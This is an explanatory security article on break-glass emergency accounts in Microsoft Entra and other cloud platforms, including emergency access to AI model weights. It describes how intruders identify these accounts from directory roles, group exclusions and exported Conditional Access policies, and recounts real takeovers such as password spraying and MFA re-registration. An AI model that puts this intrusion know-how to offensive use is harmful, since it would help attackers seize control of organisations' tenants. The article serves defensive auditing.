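# Break-glass emergency accounts: how intruders find and abuse them, and how to design emergency access to AI model weights

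## What emergency access accounts are and why normal sign-in checks do not apply to them

An emergency access account, or break-glass account, is a highly privileged account that an organisation keeps unused until its normal administrators cannot sign in. The term "break-glass" comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm, according to *Break glass access*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Organisations that run on cloud identity services need such accounts because the service that checks everyone's sign-in also checks its own administrators, so a mistake in the checks can lock out the people who could correct it.

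Suppose a company's staff sign in to their email, files and cloud servers through Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service. An administrator turns on a rule requiring everyone to use a managed device for every application, meaning a computer or phone that the company has enrolled and that meets its security settings. No administrator has such a device yet, so Entra blocks them all at their next sign-in, and they can't open the only portal where the rule can be changed. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot sign-in problems with Conditional Access* lists this configuration among those to avoid and warns that it also blocks access to the portal of Intune, the Microsoft service that manages devices.

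Enrolling a new device in Intune may offer a way out, because Microsoft says in its instructions for building the same rule that the requirement does not block enrollment. But the new device must then pass the company's compliance settings, and if those are missing or faulty, they have to be fixed in the Intune portal. Microsoft therefore warns administrators to have at least one compliant device before they start.

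### How Entra decides on a sign-in

The company's tenant is its own instance of Entra, with its users, groups, roles and policies. The new rule applied to every user in the tenant, including those with Entra's most powerful role, Global Administrator. Whoever signs up for a tenant gets this role automatically, and Microsoft says it gives access to every administrative feature. The role doesn't help its holders during the lockout, because it has no effect until they sign in.

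The rule is a Conditional Access policy. Microsoft's *Plan a Conditional Access deployment* explains these policies as if-then statements: if a user in Finance opens the payroll application, then require a managed device and multifactor authentication (MFA). MFA requires either a second proof besides a password or one strong method that combines two proofs. A policy can also block access.

Several policies can apply to one sign-in, and Entra enforces all of them together. Microsoft's *Building a Conditional Access policy* explains that Entra first collects session details, such as network location and device identity, and then works out which requirements the user has not yet met. If any applicable policy blocks access, enforcement stops and the user is denied. Otherwise the user must satisfy every requirement of every applicable policy. The administrators in the example may pass MFA and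 still fail the device requirement. Robinson (2026), who tests companies' defences by attacking them, adds in *STOP THE CAP* that trouble often comes from overlapping policies rather than one bad policy.

An exclusion exempts a given user or group from a policy. If the administrator had excluded an emergency account from the device rule, a colleague could have signed in with that account and switched the rule off. Microsoft's instructions for the rule include this exclusion and have the administrator start in report-only mode, in which Entra logs what the policy would have done without enforcing it.

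All applicable Conditional Access policies are enforced together, so the emergency account needs an exclusion in every policy that could block it. A single new policy without one can lock the account out along with everyone else. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, requires organisations to name an exclusion group when they adopt the Conditional Access policies in its blueprint for government systems, and the policies come disabled or in report-only mode.

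Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) points out that Entra generally allows access unless a Conditional Access policy applies, unlike the many firewalls that refuse whatever no rule permits. An account excluded from every policy therefore has only its own credentials to protect it, although Microsoft now separately requires MFA even for emergency accounts, according to Practical 365, a trade publication for Microsoft administrators.

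Signing in may not be enough to regain control, either. Many organisations try to avoid standing privilege, meaning a powerful role that is active all the time. Their administrators are instead "eligible" for a role and activate it for a limited period through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), an Entra service. According to Microsoft, activation can require an MFA check, a written justification or a colleague's approval. If approval is required, an administrator in the example who finds a compliant laptop must still wait for a colleague who cannot sign in.

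### How administrators lose access

A few administrators have described such lockouts on Microsoft's public support forum. Darshan M (2026), in *Locked out due conditional access policy*, reported that an MFA policy took effect before the administrators' accounts were ready for it. Every Global Administrator lost access, and the company had no break-glass account. Microsoft's data protection team had to restore access, and the reply confirming this came two weeks after the post. Bobak (2024), in *TENANT LOCKOUT*, had been locked out for almost three weeks when he asked for help, though he knew the cause and the fix. The same Microsoft team ended the lockout by excluding his Global Administrator account from the faulty policy, which somebody could have done in advance.

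*URGENT* (drau, 2026) describes a lockout whose cause is less clear. An intruder had stolen the session of a Global Administrator at a ten-person company and sent phishing emails to its contacts. A second Global Administrator responded by changing all passwords, ending all sessions and creating three Conditional Access policies, one of which required MFA for everyone. Nobody had yet registered an MFA method, and every sign-in then failed. drau blamed the MFA policy and may be right, but the error code in the post shows only that Conditional Access blocked the sign-in, and Microsoft's reply confirmed only that a policy was misconfigured. With three new policies in force, the people locked out could not easily tell which one was blocking them.

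These are users' own reports with short replies from Microsoft staff, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They show that if no administrator can sign in and there is no emergency account, Microsoft's advice is to open a support request and wait.

Oddly, a faulty Conditional Access policy is not among the five situations that Microsoft lists as reasons to have an emergency account. It turns up further down the same guidance, in the advice on exclusions. The five are these:

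- Federation fails. Many companies do not let Entra check their staff's credentials directly. Entra redirects each user to an identity provider that the company runs or rents, an arrangement known as federation. If that provider or the network link to it goes down, the redirect leads nowhere, even though Entra itself is working.
- MFA becomes impossible. The MFA service may have an outage, or the administrators may all have lost the use of their registered devices. Microsoft's example is a mobile network failure that hits administrators who registered only phone calls and text messages. They may then be unable to activate a role as well.
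- The last Global Administrator leaves. Entra refuses to delete the last account that holds the role. It cannot stop someone from deleting or disabling the matching account in the company's own on-premises directory, and that may put the cloud account beyond recovery.
- A disaster takes out phones or other networks. Here several checks can fail at once, and for the same reason.
- Nobody can approve. Every holder of Global Administrator and of Privileged Role Administrator (the role that manages other people's roles) is merely eligible, activation requires approval, and the company has named no approvers. In that case the approvers are by default the active holders of those same two roles, and there are none.

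The fifth is a deadlock that involves no outage. A safeguard in PIM prevents the removal of the last active assignments to these roles, but Microsoft still treats the deadlock as a real possibility in its emergency guidance.

An emergency account works during these failures because it does not depend on whatever has failed. Entra checks its credentials itself, with no redirect. The account belongs to no single employee, uses a different sign-in method from the everyday administrator accounts, and has a permanently active Global Administrator role. Emergency accounts deal with administrator lockout, in which nobody can manage the tenant. Microsoft distinguishes this from user lockout, in which staff cannot reach their applications. For user lockout, Microsoft recommends giving users a choice of checks, such as MFA or a managed device, so that losing one does not stop their work.

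### The conflict between availability and protection

Any sign-in check on an emergency account can fail during the emergency, but removing it leaves an intruder with one less check to pass. The table shows this trade-off for four common checks.

| Check on an ordinary administrator | How it can fail on the day | What an intruder gains if the emergency account skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed device | No administrator has a compliant device, or the compliance settings are faulty | Any computer will do |
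| MFA by phone | The mobile network is down, or the phones are lost | A stolen password is enough, unless another strong method takes its place |
| Permitted country or network | The office network is down, or staff are travelling | Any location will do |
| Role activation with approval | No approver can sign in | Full power at once, with no colleague to persuade |

The trade-off is less stark than it looks in the table, because checks fail in different circumstances. A check is a problem mainly if it is likely to fail at the same time as the normal way in. A hardware security key kept in a safe works without a mobile network, so requiring one adds little risk of lockout when the phones stop working. A device rule is riskier, since a mistake in device management may itself be the emergency. Alarms create almost no conflict, because sending the security team a message whenever someone uses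 the account does not stop a legitimate administrator from signing in.

How much the missing checks matter also depends on the intruder. A criminal who tries stolen passwords against thousands of companies has little reason to look for this account. Nobody uses it from day to day, so nobody is likely to type its password into a fake login page, and ordinary accounts are easier to get. A state intruder, meaning a hacking group that works for or with a government, can stay in a network for months and has time to learn which accounts the policies leave out. Robinson wrote in February 2026 that an ordinary user could still export a tenant's Conditional Access policies through an older Microsoft interface. The intruder can then wait for someone to take the credentials out of the safe during a drill or an outage, or to store a copy carelessly. The account is also useful for a long stay, since its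 role does not expire and it has no individual owner who might question a strange sign-in.

That argument from incentives has a weak point, because an account that nobody uses is also the easiest to watch. Google Cloud tells its customers that any activity by an emergency user outside an emergency probably indicates suspicious behaviour. For an intruder who wants to stay hidden, a well-monitored emergency account is a worse choice than a busy administrator's account, where sign-ins are routine. The patient intruder's advantage is largest where the organisation has exempted the emergency account from normal sign-in checks but neglected to monitor its use.

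Emergencies and intrusions can also happen at the same time, so the people who open the safe may be doing so with an intruder already inside the network. For example, drau's company locked itself out while responding to an attack, and AWS lists a security incident at the identity provider as one reason to use break-glass access. Microsoft advises companies that turn off MFA during an outage to assume that attackers will be trying passwords in the meantime.

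### Other platforms, and what an AI lab adds

Other large platforms have the same kind of account. Each customer account in Amazon's cloud, AWS, begins with a root user that has access to everything in it. AWS requires MFA for the root user and suggests that one group of people hold the password and another the MFA device. For larger organisations, AWS also recommends at least two break-glass users in the central management account, with a role that can bypass the organisation's usual restrictions. Google Cloud's emergency users are super administrators who do not go through the customer's single sign-on. Google advises excluding at least one of them from all access policies.

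Okta, which sells identity services, tells customers to keep more than one active Super Administrator, but a second one does not help much if the same sign-in rule can lock out both. In *SEV-1*, a post on Okta's developer forum, a customer described a rule that sent users to an outside identity provider based on their email domain. Both Super Administrators had addresses in that domain, so the rule redirected them too. Okta then rejected their logins, and nobody else could turn the rule off.

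An AI lab faces the same problems while protecting something more valuable, its model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported in 2024 that the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models relied on Entra for authentication. That may have changed, since OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was raising security standards in the environments where it trains and evaluates models. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Global Administrator can take the right to grant access to every Azure subscription in the tenant, so at a lab that uses Entra this way, an emergency account matters well beyond email and user management. Bobak's company got its tenant back after being shut out for almost three weeks, but a lab cannot get back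 weights that someone else has copied. A lab therefore has reason to accept a slower recovery from a lockout than an ordinary company would.

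## How intruders find emergency accounts

An intruder who takes over one ordinary employee's account can usually work out which accounts are for emergencies, because Entra lets every employee read most of the directory. According to Microsoft, a member user (anyone whose account belongs to the tenant) can by default list all users and groups, see who is in any group whose membership isn't hidden, and see every administrative role and who holds it. Guests from other organisations see much less.

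A security team can measure its exposure by signing in with a test account that has no special rights and recording everything it can learn about the emergency accounts. The Entra portal is a poor guide to what such an account can read. Entra has a setting that keeps ordinary users out of the portal, but Microsoft warns that it is not a security measure. The same data remains available through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read and change data in Microsoft's cloud. A stricter setting stops ordinary users from reading other users' details at all. Microsoft advises against it, partly because, as Truesec's *Exporting Conditional Access Policies As an End User* explains, employees can then no longer add colleagues to Teams or SharePoint sites. Most organisations will have to assume that an intruder can read the directory.

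### What gives the accounts away

Intruders find emergency accounts mainly by looking at who holds the Global Administrator role. An emergency account has to hold the role, and in a company with thousands of staff, the list of holders may have only a handful of names.

An intruder can learn nearly as much from how an account holds the role, since an emergency account has it permanently, while everyday administrators are often only eligible for it. Mollema, who wrote ROADtools, the best-known toolkit for mapping an Entra directory, reports in *Evolving ROADtools* that ordinary users can see eligible assignments as well as active ones. An everyday administrator who has just activated the role will also appear as active, but checking again a day later should distinguish that account from an emergency one.

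Following good advice can also make emergency accounts easier to recognise. They exist only in Entra, not in the company's own directory, so their addresses usually end in onmicrosoft.com, the domain that comes with every tenant. Nobody reads email on them, so they often have no licence. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, recommends keeping them out of user groups, mailboxes and Teams. This reduces their exposure to phishing, but it also means their directory entries don't look much like a person's.

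Some organisations make these accounts even easier to find by putting "breakglass" in their names. An intruder can also find them without reading any policies if the group that exempts them from Conditional Access has "emergency exclusion" in its name and its membership isn't hidden.

A lack of recent sign-ins would also be a strong sign, but it is harder to check. Microsoft's list of default permissions does not include reading other users' sign-in dates, so an intruder would probably need a role that can read sign-in reports.

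Intruders may learn more from internal documents than from the directory. A disaster recovery plan on SharePoint might name the accounts, the safe and the people with keys to it. The audit should therefore include searching with an ordinary employee's access for phrases such as "break-glass" and "Global Administrator", and checking whether any result leads to a password vault entry that the employee can open.

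### An example with five accounts

Suppose a company has 400 users, and five accounts hold or can activate the Global Administrator role. The company has given its two emergency accounts the names of invented people.

| Account | Global Administrator role | Address | Licence | In a group excluded from every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara Okafor (admin) | Eligible | Company domain | None | No |
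| Jonas Lind (admin) | Eligible | Company domain | Yes | No |
| Mail migration | Active | onmicrosoft.com | None | No |
| Peter Marsh | Active | onmicrosoft.com | None | Yes |
| Clara Voss | Active | onmicrosoft.com | None | Yes |

An intruder learns little from a missing licence, since four of the five accounts have none and neither do the accounts for the company's meeting rooms. Looking for a permanently active role narrows the list to three. Addresses and licences can't narrow it further, because the mail migration account, left over from an old project, looks the same as the other two in both respects.

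The exclusion group also has three members: Marsh, Voss and the account that synchronises the company's directory with Entra. The synchronisation account is not a Global Administrator, so an intruder who checks both group membership and role can identify Marsh and Voss. An intruder who cannot find out which group the policies exclude still has only three candidates.

The company should also worry about the migration account, because it has the same power as the emergency accounts and probably nobody is watching it.

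### Whether ordinary users can still read the policies

In this example, the exclusion group confirms which accounts are for emergencies, so it matters whether an ordinary user can read Conditional Access policies. Sophos notes that only users with certain roles can open them in the portal. But for years anyone in the tenant could retrieve them through Azure AD Graph, the older interface that Microsoft Graph replaces.

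Truesec, a Swedish security company, downloaded every policy in a tenant with only an end user's rights. It used an access token, a temporary pass that a program presents with each request. The policies identified users and devices by codes, which Truesec looked up in the directory to produce a readable file. Truesec reported this to Microsoft in March 2023, and Microsoft replied that the behaviour was "by design". Microsoft had given Sophos's researchers much the same answer in 2022 about their findings on Azure AD Graph and Conditional Access.

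Once intruders have the policies, they can work out which ones could ever apply to a given user. Robinson built a tool that does this from an exported set. It would find none for a fully exempted emergency account. The tool never contacts the tenant, so this stage creates no sign-ins for defenders to notice.

Microsoft has been closing Azure AD Graph in stages. It announced that applications with extended access would lose it from early September 2025. According to Mollema, Microsoft blocked customers' own applications in the third quarter of that year, and in October it blocked the Microsoft application that his tool, ROADtools, had been using by default. Other Microsoft applications kept their access, and Mollema found about 100 that could still obtain the kind of token ROADtools needed. He switched the tool to one of them.

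Around June 2026, Mollema wrote that Azure AD Graph was "already blocked for almost all apps", while Elastic's *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* reported the same year that it still answered requests in most tenants. Both can be true if a few applications still work, and an intruder needs only one. In Elastic's test tenant, Azure AD Graph refused requests made through one Microsoft application and answered those made through another.

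It is unclear whether an ordinary user can still export the policies in December 2026. Robinson's report from February is the latest direct evidence that the export worked. Elastic's later test shows that the interface was still returning directory data, but not that an ordinary user could still export the policies. Microsoft says Azure AD Graph is in a "phased retirement cycle" but does not say the retirement is complete, so the audit should test whether the export still works. Even if it now fails, anyone who controlled an account in the tenant earlier may have kept a copy of the policies.

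Microsoft Graph is stricter than Azure AD Graph. Robinson and Mollema both report that it hides Conditional Access policies from users without the right role or permission. Microsoft's list of default permissions says that members can read "all properties of policies", but that apparently doesn't cover these. Such users can still list other users, visible group memberships and role holders. When Azure AD Graph closes, the intruder in the example will no longer be able to read the last column of the table directly, but the rest will still be available.

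### What escaped policy until mid-2026

Until recently, an intruder with a stolen password could sometimes read the directory without passing MFA. The gap affected tenants with a policy that covered all resources but excluded at least one. A resource is a service or application that holds data, such as Exchange or Microsoft Graph. Exempting an emergency account did not open this gap, because that excludes a user, not a resource.

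Suppose a company requires MFA for everything except a lunch-ordering app that can't handle it. When employees sign in, the app also requests their names and email addresses from Microsoft Graph. If Entra had applied the MFA policy to that request, the exclusion would have been useless, because administrators cannot exclude Microsoft Graph itself. Microsoft therefore let through requests for only a few basic permissions, known as baseline scopes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Tightens Conditional Access Processing for Baseline Scopes* (2026) lists these as standard sign-in permissions, such as "openid" and "email", and a small set of directory permissions, such as "User.Read". This exemption applied to every app, not just the one the company had excluded.

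Mollema found in *Bypassing Conditional Access policies that have a resource exclusion* (2026) that the gap exposed much more than the victim's own profile, because for some of Microsoft's own applications, Microsoft Graph ignored the limits written into the token. One application's token should have allowed only basic profile access, but the application could read the tenant's users, groups, devices, contacts, applications and directory roles. Directory roles would clearly be the most useful of these to someone looking for emergency accounts.

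Mollema had seen policies at real organisations that an intruder could have bypassed this way. A few applications even let users change the directory, if they had the rights to do so. The gap did not expose mail or files. Microsoft had documented a workaround, but it failed when an application requested even fewer permissions.

Microsoft now enforces these policies on baseline-scope sign-ins too. Microsoft's *Upcoming Conditional Access change* (2026) gives a start date of 15 June, moved from 13 May, and Office 365 for IT Pros expected the worldwide rollout to finish by mid-August. Microsoft's *Completed* (2026), a 6 July notice to administrators, says that the change has reached their tenant and that tenants that had opted out will keep that setting, so the audit should check for a forgotten opt-out. The change makes a stolen password less useful on its own, but it doesn't restrict an intruder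 who has already passed the checks, for example by stealing a signed-in employee's session.

### State groups that have used ROADtools

Mollema released ROADtools in 2020 for security testing and research. One part copies the directory into a database the user can browse, and another obtains and exchanges access tokens. *Paved With Intent*, published in May 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three cases in which state-linked groups used the toolkit or something very similar.

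The earliest involves the Russian group behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, now called Midnight Blizzard by Microsoft and formerly NOBELIUM. Unit 42 writes that the group used ROADtools to map its victims' directories. The original report, Microsoft's *NOBELIUM targeting delegated administrative privileges to facilitate broader attacks* (2021), is slightly less specific about the tools. It covers a campaign against IT service providers and their customers that began by May 2021. Microsoft saw the group map directories with scripted tools, "including but not limited to" ROADtools or AADInternals, a similar toolkit.

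In the second case, the Iranian group Peach Sandstorm got into accounts in 2023 by trying common passwords against many users, then explored the victims' systems with tools including ROADtools, according to Unit 42's summary of another Microsoft report.

The third case is weaker evidence for mapping. In 2025 the security company Volexity described a phishing campaign by a state-affiliated group it calls UTA0355. The group registered its own device in a victim's tenant and obtained a token with full access to Microsoft Graph. Unit 42 says the tooling matched the token part of ROADtools. DeJesus, a researcher at Elastic, later reproduced what appears to be the same attack in a controlled environment and examined how ROADtools could be used in it. The reproduction shows that the method is practical, but neither it nor the match Unit 42 reported establishes which software UTA0355 ran.

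Unit 42 does not report that any of these groups was looking for emergency accounts. But the first two had collected, or could easily have collected, the role and group records that identify these accounts. A patient intruder who maps a directory would probably look at the list of Global Administrators.

### Whether to disguise the names

Jisc advises organisations to choose names that conceal the accounts' purpose, avoiding words such as "Breakglass" and "Admin". This takes little effort and defeats an intruder who only searches for revealing words or who has a list of usernames without their roles, but it can't hide the roles themselves. In the example, the intruder found Peter Marsh and Clara Voss despite their unremarkable names. The disguise also fails if the name of the exclusion group or the wording of the recovery plan reveals what the accounts are for.

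Giving an emergency account an ordinary person's name may fool the company's own staff more than it fools intruders. During an intrusion, responders look for accounts that the intruder has added, and Microsoft reported that NOBELIUM created users and granted them roles to keep its access. A permanent Global Administrator with no licence, no mailbox and an exemption from every policy looks like such an account. A responder who doesn't recognise the name "Peter Marsh" might disable the account just before the company needs it. It would be worse if the intruder created a third account in the same style and everyone assumed it was one of the emergency accounts.

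A dull name is fine as long as responders can recognise the account. The incident plan should list each emergency account's name and its permanent identifier, which doesn't change if the account is renamed, on a page that ordinary employees can't open. An invented person's name seems a poor choice, because someone removing former employees' accounts could delete it. Nobody appears to have measured whether disguised names slow intruders down. Since an account's role reveals so much, helping responders recognise the accounts probably matters more than disguising them.

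### Traces in the activity logs

Intruders map a directory by reading it, and for years much of that reading left no record that customers could see. When Truesec exported its policies, the log showed a sign-in to a Microsoft administration tool but none of the requests that followed. Microsoft has since added activity logs that record individual requests. The log for Microsoft Graph became generally available in April 2024, and the one for Azure AD Graph appeared only in early 2026. As the security blog jeffreyappel.nl points out, each log covers only its own interface, so a team that watched only Microsoft Graph would have missed ROADtools in its original form.

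Administrators have to switch on both logs. Elastic warns that the newer one is a separate category and stays off even in tenants that have exported other Entra logs for years. The logs can be large and expensive to keep, so jeffreyappel.nl suggests sending the Azure AD Graph log to cheaper storage and extracting only the suspicious events for closer monitoring.

A full mapping run is easy to spot if the right log is on. Elastic ran ROADtools against its test tenant and recorded about 2,000 requests in roughly a minute. One of Elastic's detection rules looks for at least 500 requests from a single identity, made with the software library that ROADtools uses by default. Intruders can easily change the name their software reports, so Unit 42 recommends also looking at behaviour, especially bursts of repetitive queries for users, groups and applications, which legitimate administrators rarely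 make in bulk. Unit 42 also tells defenders to move their detections from the log for the old interface, Azure AD Graph, to the Microsoft Graph log, but they would do better to watch both as long as Azure AD Graph still accepts requests in their tenant.

These rules are much less likely to catch someone who wants only the emergency accounts. Reading the members of one role and the details of five users takes a few requests, which an intruder could spread over a week. Another Elastic rule might help. It fires when a user reaches Azure AD Graph through an application they have not used there in the previous 14 days, but it would miss a slow search through Microsoft Graph.

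Requests through other interfaces may not appear in either log. Mollema notes that Microsoft's portals read PIM data through an undocumented interface, and that ordinary users can query most of that data. In the conference talk *Rebuilding ROADRecon for the Modern Entra Environment*, Byrne presented a rebuilt version of ROADtools' mapping part that also uses undocumented interfaces, and discussed whether defenders can detect such use.

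The self-audit can also test logging and alerts. After the test account has found the emergency accounts, once quickly with a mapping tool and once slowly by hand, the security team can check which of its requests were logged and whether any raised an alert. The logs don't cover activity from before logging began, so a tenant that first recorded Azure AD Graph requests in 2026 can't use them to tell whether somebody exported its policies in 2024.

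## What state and criminal intruders have done with weakly protected administrator accounts

No public report appears to describe a state intruder getting into an organisation through a sealed emergency account. Most discussion of the danger is hypothetical. Attic Security's *Emergency access account used*, for example, lists a compromised password vault, physical theft and social engineering as ways an intruder might obtain the credentials.

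The evidence is therefore indirect. Intruders have repeatedly taken over accounts that had some of the same weaknesses: nobody used them, they lacked MFA, a policy did not apply to them, or they had more power than they needed. The published cases and technical write-ups describe five kinds of abuse:

- Using a stolen or guessed credential.
- Taking over an account by resetting its password or registering the intruder's own MFA method.
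- Adding an account to a group that Conditional Access policies exclude.
- Creating a new administrator.
- Forging access tokens, so that the intruder needs no account at all.

Stolen credentials and account takeovers threaten the emergency account directly. Intruders can add an account to an excluded group only where one exists, and many organisations create such a group for their emergency accounts. Intruders who add new administrators or forge tokens can take control of the tenant even if the organisation guards its emergency accounts perfectly.

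### Guessed and leaked passwords

The Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's corporate email after guessing a password. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), it used password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. Here it targeted a limited number of accounts, made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so that neither the failures nor the addresses would stand out. It guessed the password to an old test-tenant account that did not have MFA turned on.

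The group got its elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment from an old test application, not from this account, which Microsoft does not describe as an administrator's. After taking over the application, the intruders created more applications and a new user account to approve those applications' permissions. They then used the old application to grant a role that gives access to mailboxes. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024.

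Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had MFA. Presumably the account was older than the rule and nobody had applied the rule to it later. An emergency account can end up in the same position if an organisation creates it, excludes it from every policy and then tightens the rules for everyone else.

Password spraying will not guess the strong, randomly generated passwords that Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for. Where a password is weak, counting failed sign-ins may not reveal the attack. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a network of hijacked routers that makes very few attempts against many accounts at each target. Storm-0940, a Chinese group, then uses the passwords the network finds.

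A much more conspicuous campaign in June 2026 succeeded against companies that thought they had MFA. *No (Bad) CAP* (2026), by the security company Huntress, reports more than 81 million sign-in attempts against the company's customers between 12 and 26 June. The intruders, whom Huntress has not identified, got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, or about one account per million attempts. They appear to have used passwords that had leaked in earlier breaches and never been changed. They tried these passwords through Azure's command-line tool, using a sign-in method that passes the password straight to Entra with no interactive prompt for MFA.

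On the worst day, 22 June, the intruders got into accounts at 23 businesses. Eight had no MFA policy. The other 15 had one in Conditional Access, but it did not enforce MFA on these sign-ins. Some policies covered only certain applications, such as the admin portals, or only certain groups, such as administrators. Others waived MFA for trusted locations, and a geolocation error placed the intruders' IP address in the United States. Two were still in report-only mode.

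Huntress advises companies to require MFA unconditionally for all users, applications and client types. If an emergency account is exempt from all of a company's own MFA rules, only Microsoft's separate MFA requirement still applies, and it may have gaps. TechRepublic's *Azure CLI Password Spray Attack Exposes Microsoft 365 MFA Gap* (2026) reports that a Microsoft requirement from September 2025 applies to user accounts in the command-line tool. The June sign-ins still succeeded, and neither TechRepublic nor Huntress explains why. A security team can check its own tenant for such gaps by attempting a password-only sign-in with a test account that has no privileges but the same exclusions as the emergency account.

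Blocking the intruders' addresses did not end the campaign. A hosting provider had cut off the customer responsible by 2 July, but the spraying moved to a second provider and then a third, where it reached roughly 1.5 million attempts a day.

Leaked passwords can also give an intruder direct access to an administrator's account. *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, a 2024 advisory from the US cyber security agency CISA, describes an intrusion at an unnamed state government organisation. The organisation had not promptly disabled the account of an administrator who had left. An unidentified intruder signed in to it with a password that had probably leaked elsewhere, and reached a server where a second administrator's credentials were stored. Neither account had MFA, and the second had administrative rights over both the local network and the Azure tenant.

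The intruder ran a set of directory queries in 73 seconds and apparently offered the results for sale. CISA found no sign that the intruder moved into Azure, although the second account could have allowed it. For anyone storing an emergency credential, the most worrying detail is the copy of the second account's credential on the server. That copy would have been useless on its own if the account had also required a hardware key.

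### Password resets and newly registered MFA methods

The closest published parallel to the takeover of an emergency account is an attack by Storm-0501, a criminal extortion group, which Microsoft described in August 2025. The target was a large enterprise whose subsidiaries had separate tenants. The group already controlled part of the local network, including a server that synchronises accounts from the local directory to Entra. It mapped the first tenant and tried to sign in as several privileged users. MFA and Conditional Access blocked the attempts, which is why Microsoft believes the passwords were valid.

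The group then moved to a second tenant. There it found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no person, came from the local directory and had no MFA method registered. The takeover went like this:

1. The group reset the account's password in the local directory, and the normal synchronisation carried the new password to Entra.
2. It signed in with that password. Since the account had no MFA method, Entra asked the intruder to register one, and the intruder could pass MFA checks from then on.
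3. A Conditional Access policy still required a device joined to both the local directory and Entra. The group failed from several company machines before it found a server that qualified.
4. As Global Administrator, it gave itself control of the Azure subscriptions, copied the company's data out and deleted much of what was left, including backups.

The group then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams. Some data survived the deletion because of storage protections that the group could not remove.

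Both tenants belonged to the same enterprise and faced the same intruder, so the comparison is unusually informative. The intruder failed in the first tenant despite having valid passwords, but succeeded in the second through one neglected account.

An emergency account built to current guidance would have withstood these steps. It exists only in Entra, so resetting a password in the local directory would not change its password. It also has a hardware key already registered, so an intruder with only the password couldn't just register another MFA method. Microsoft recommends both precautions for privileged accounts. A badly built emergency account might have been compromised faster than the one in the attack, because it would have been exempt from the device rule that delayed the group. Microsoft's MFA requirement might not have helped, because if nobody had registered a method, Entra could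 have prompted whoever signed in first to register one.

Russian state actors had exploited a similar weakness in 2021. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access*, a March 2022 advisory written with the FBI, says they guessed the simple password of an account at an unnamed non-governmental organisation. The account was no longer enrolled in Duo, the organisation's MFA service, after long inactivity, but it still worked in the local directory. Duo's default settings let a dormant account enrol a new device, so the intruders enrolled theirs.

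They then used a Windows flaw to gain administrator rights, and cut the connection between the organisation's systems and Duo's server. By default, Duo for Windows failed open, meaning that it let users in when it could not reach that server. The intruders could now use other accounts without MFA, and they went on to access the organisation's cloud storage and email. CISA notes that any MFA product can fail open.

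Failing open, like an emergency account, keeps an MFA outage from locking people out. But it applies to every user, and an intruder who can imitate an outage can trigger it. An organisation with a working emergency account can instead set MFA to block everyone else during an outage, because somebody can still get in to fix the problem.

CISA also tells organisations to disable inactive accounts in both the directory and the MFA system, which would have stopped the first step of this attack. A clean-up script that follows this advice literally would also disable the emergency accounts, which are inactive by design. The script therefore needs an explicit exception for them, and somebody should review that exception.

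### Changed exclusions and new administrators

An intruder who already has enough privileges doesn't need the emergency account. Servtep's *EVADE IMPAIR 008 CA Exclusion* describes how an intruder could exempt an account from Conditional Access policies by adding it to an excluded group, but no public incident report appears to record anyone doing this.

There is better evidence that intruders create new administrator accounts, although the most destructive case remains partly unconfirmed. On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the American medical technology company Stryker worldwide. In an alert a week later, CISA (2026) named the company and the date, and said the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment.

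The US government links the attack to Iran. The Justice Department announced on 19 March that it had seized four websites belonging to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. It said the ministry had used one of them, under the name "Handala", to claim credit for a destructive attack on an American medical technology firm. The announcement does not name Stryker, but the date and description match. According to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026), the department calls Handala one of several public personas of a hacking unit in the ministry.

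The intruders' method is less certain. The threat intelligence company SOCRadar summarises reports that they compromised an administrator account, created a new Global Administrator and used Intune to wipe Stryker's devices remotely. It cites the news site BleepingComputer, whose source said nearly 80,000 devices were wiped in three hours. The attackers claimed to have erased data from more than 200,000 systems, according to MassDevice. Notebookcheck reports that a security researcher found Stryker administrator credentials in data collected by password-stealing malware. Stryker has not confirmed that the intruders got in with those credentials, or the full sequence that SOCRadar describes.

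Early statements about an attack can also be wrong. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) first reported no sign of malware, but by 23 March the company's investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders had used to hide their activity. Stryker also said its teams had reacted quickly to "regain access", which suggests that staff had been locked out of at least some systems. The updates do not mention an emergency account. On 9 April, about four weeks after the attack, Stryker reported that its manufacturing was fully operational again.

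After the attack, CISA urged organisations to use phishing-resistant MFA and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. If the reports are right, the approval rule could have prevented most of the damage. But an intruder who can create one administrator account may be able to create another to approve the request, so organisations also need an alarm whenever a new Global Administrator is added.

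The new administrator can also be an application. In *Entra Identity Compromised*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Aliff Nrd (2025) reported that an intruder had got into a privileged account by password spraying and then permanently assigned the Global Administrator role to an application's identity, bypassing PIM. The report is unverified, and the application's name looks like that of a security product, so the assignment may have been legitimate. The method would still suit a patient intruder because, as TechRepublic notes, Microsoft's MFA requirement for the command-line tool does not cover applications' identities.

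### Forged tokens

The China-based group Storm-0558 read its victims' email in 2023 without signing in to their accounts. It had acquired a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer services, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the group use it for business email too (Microsoft, 2023). The group began accessing email on 15 May and affected about 25 organisations, including government agencies. Microsoft started investigating on 16 June, after a customer reported suspicious activity.

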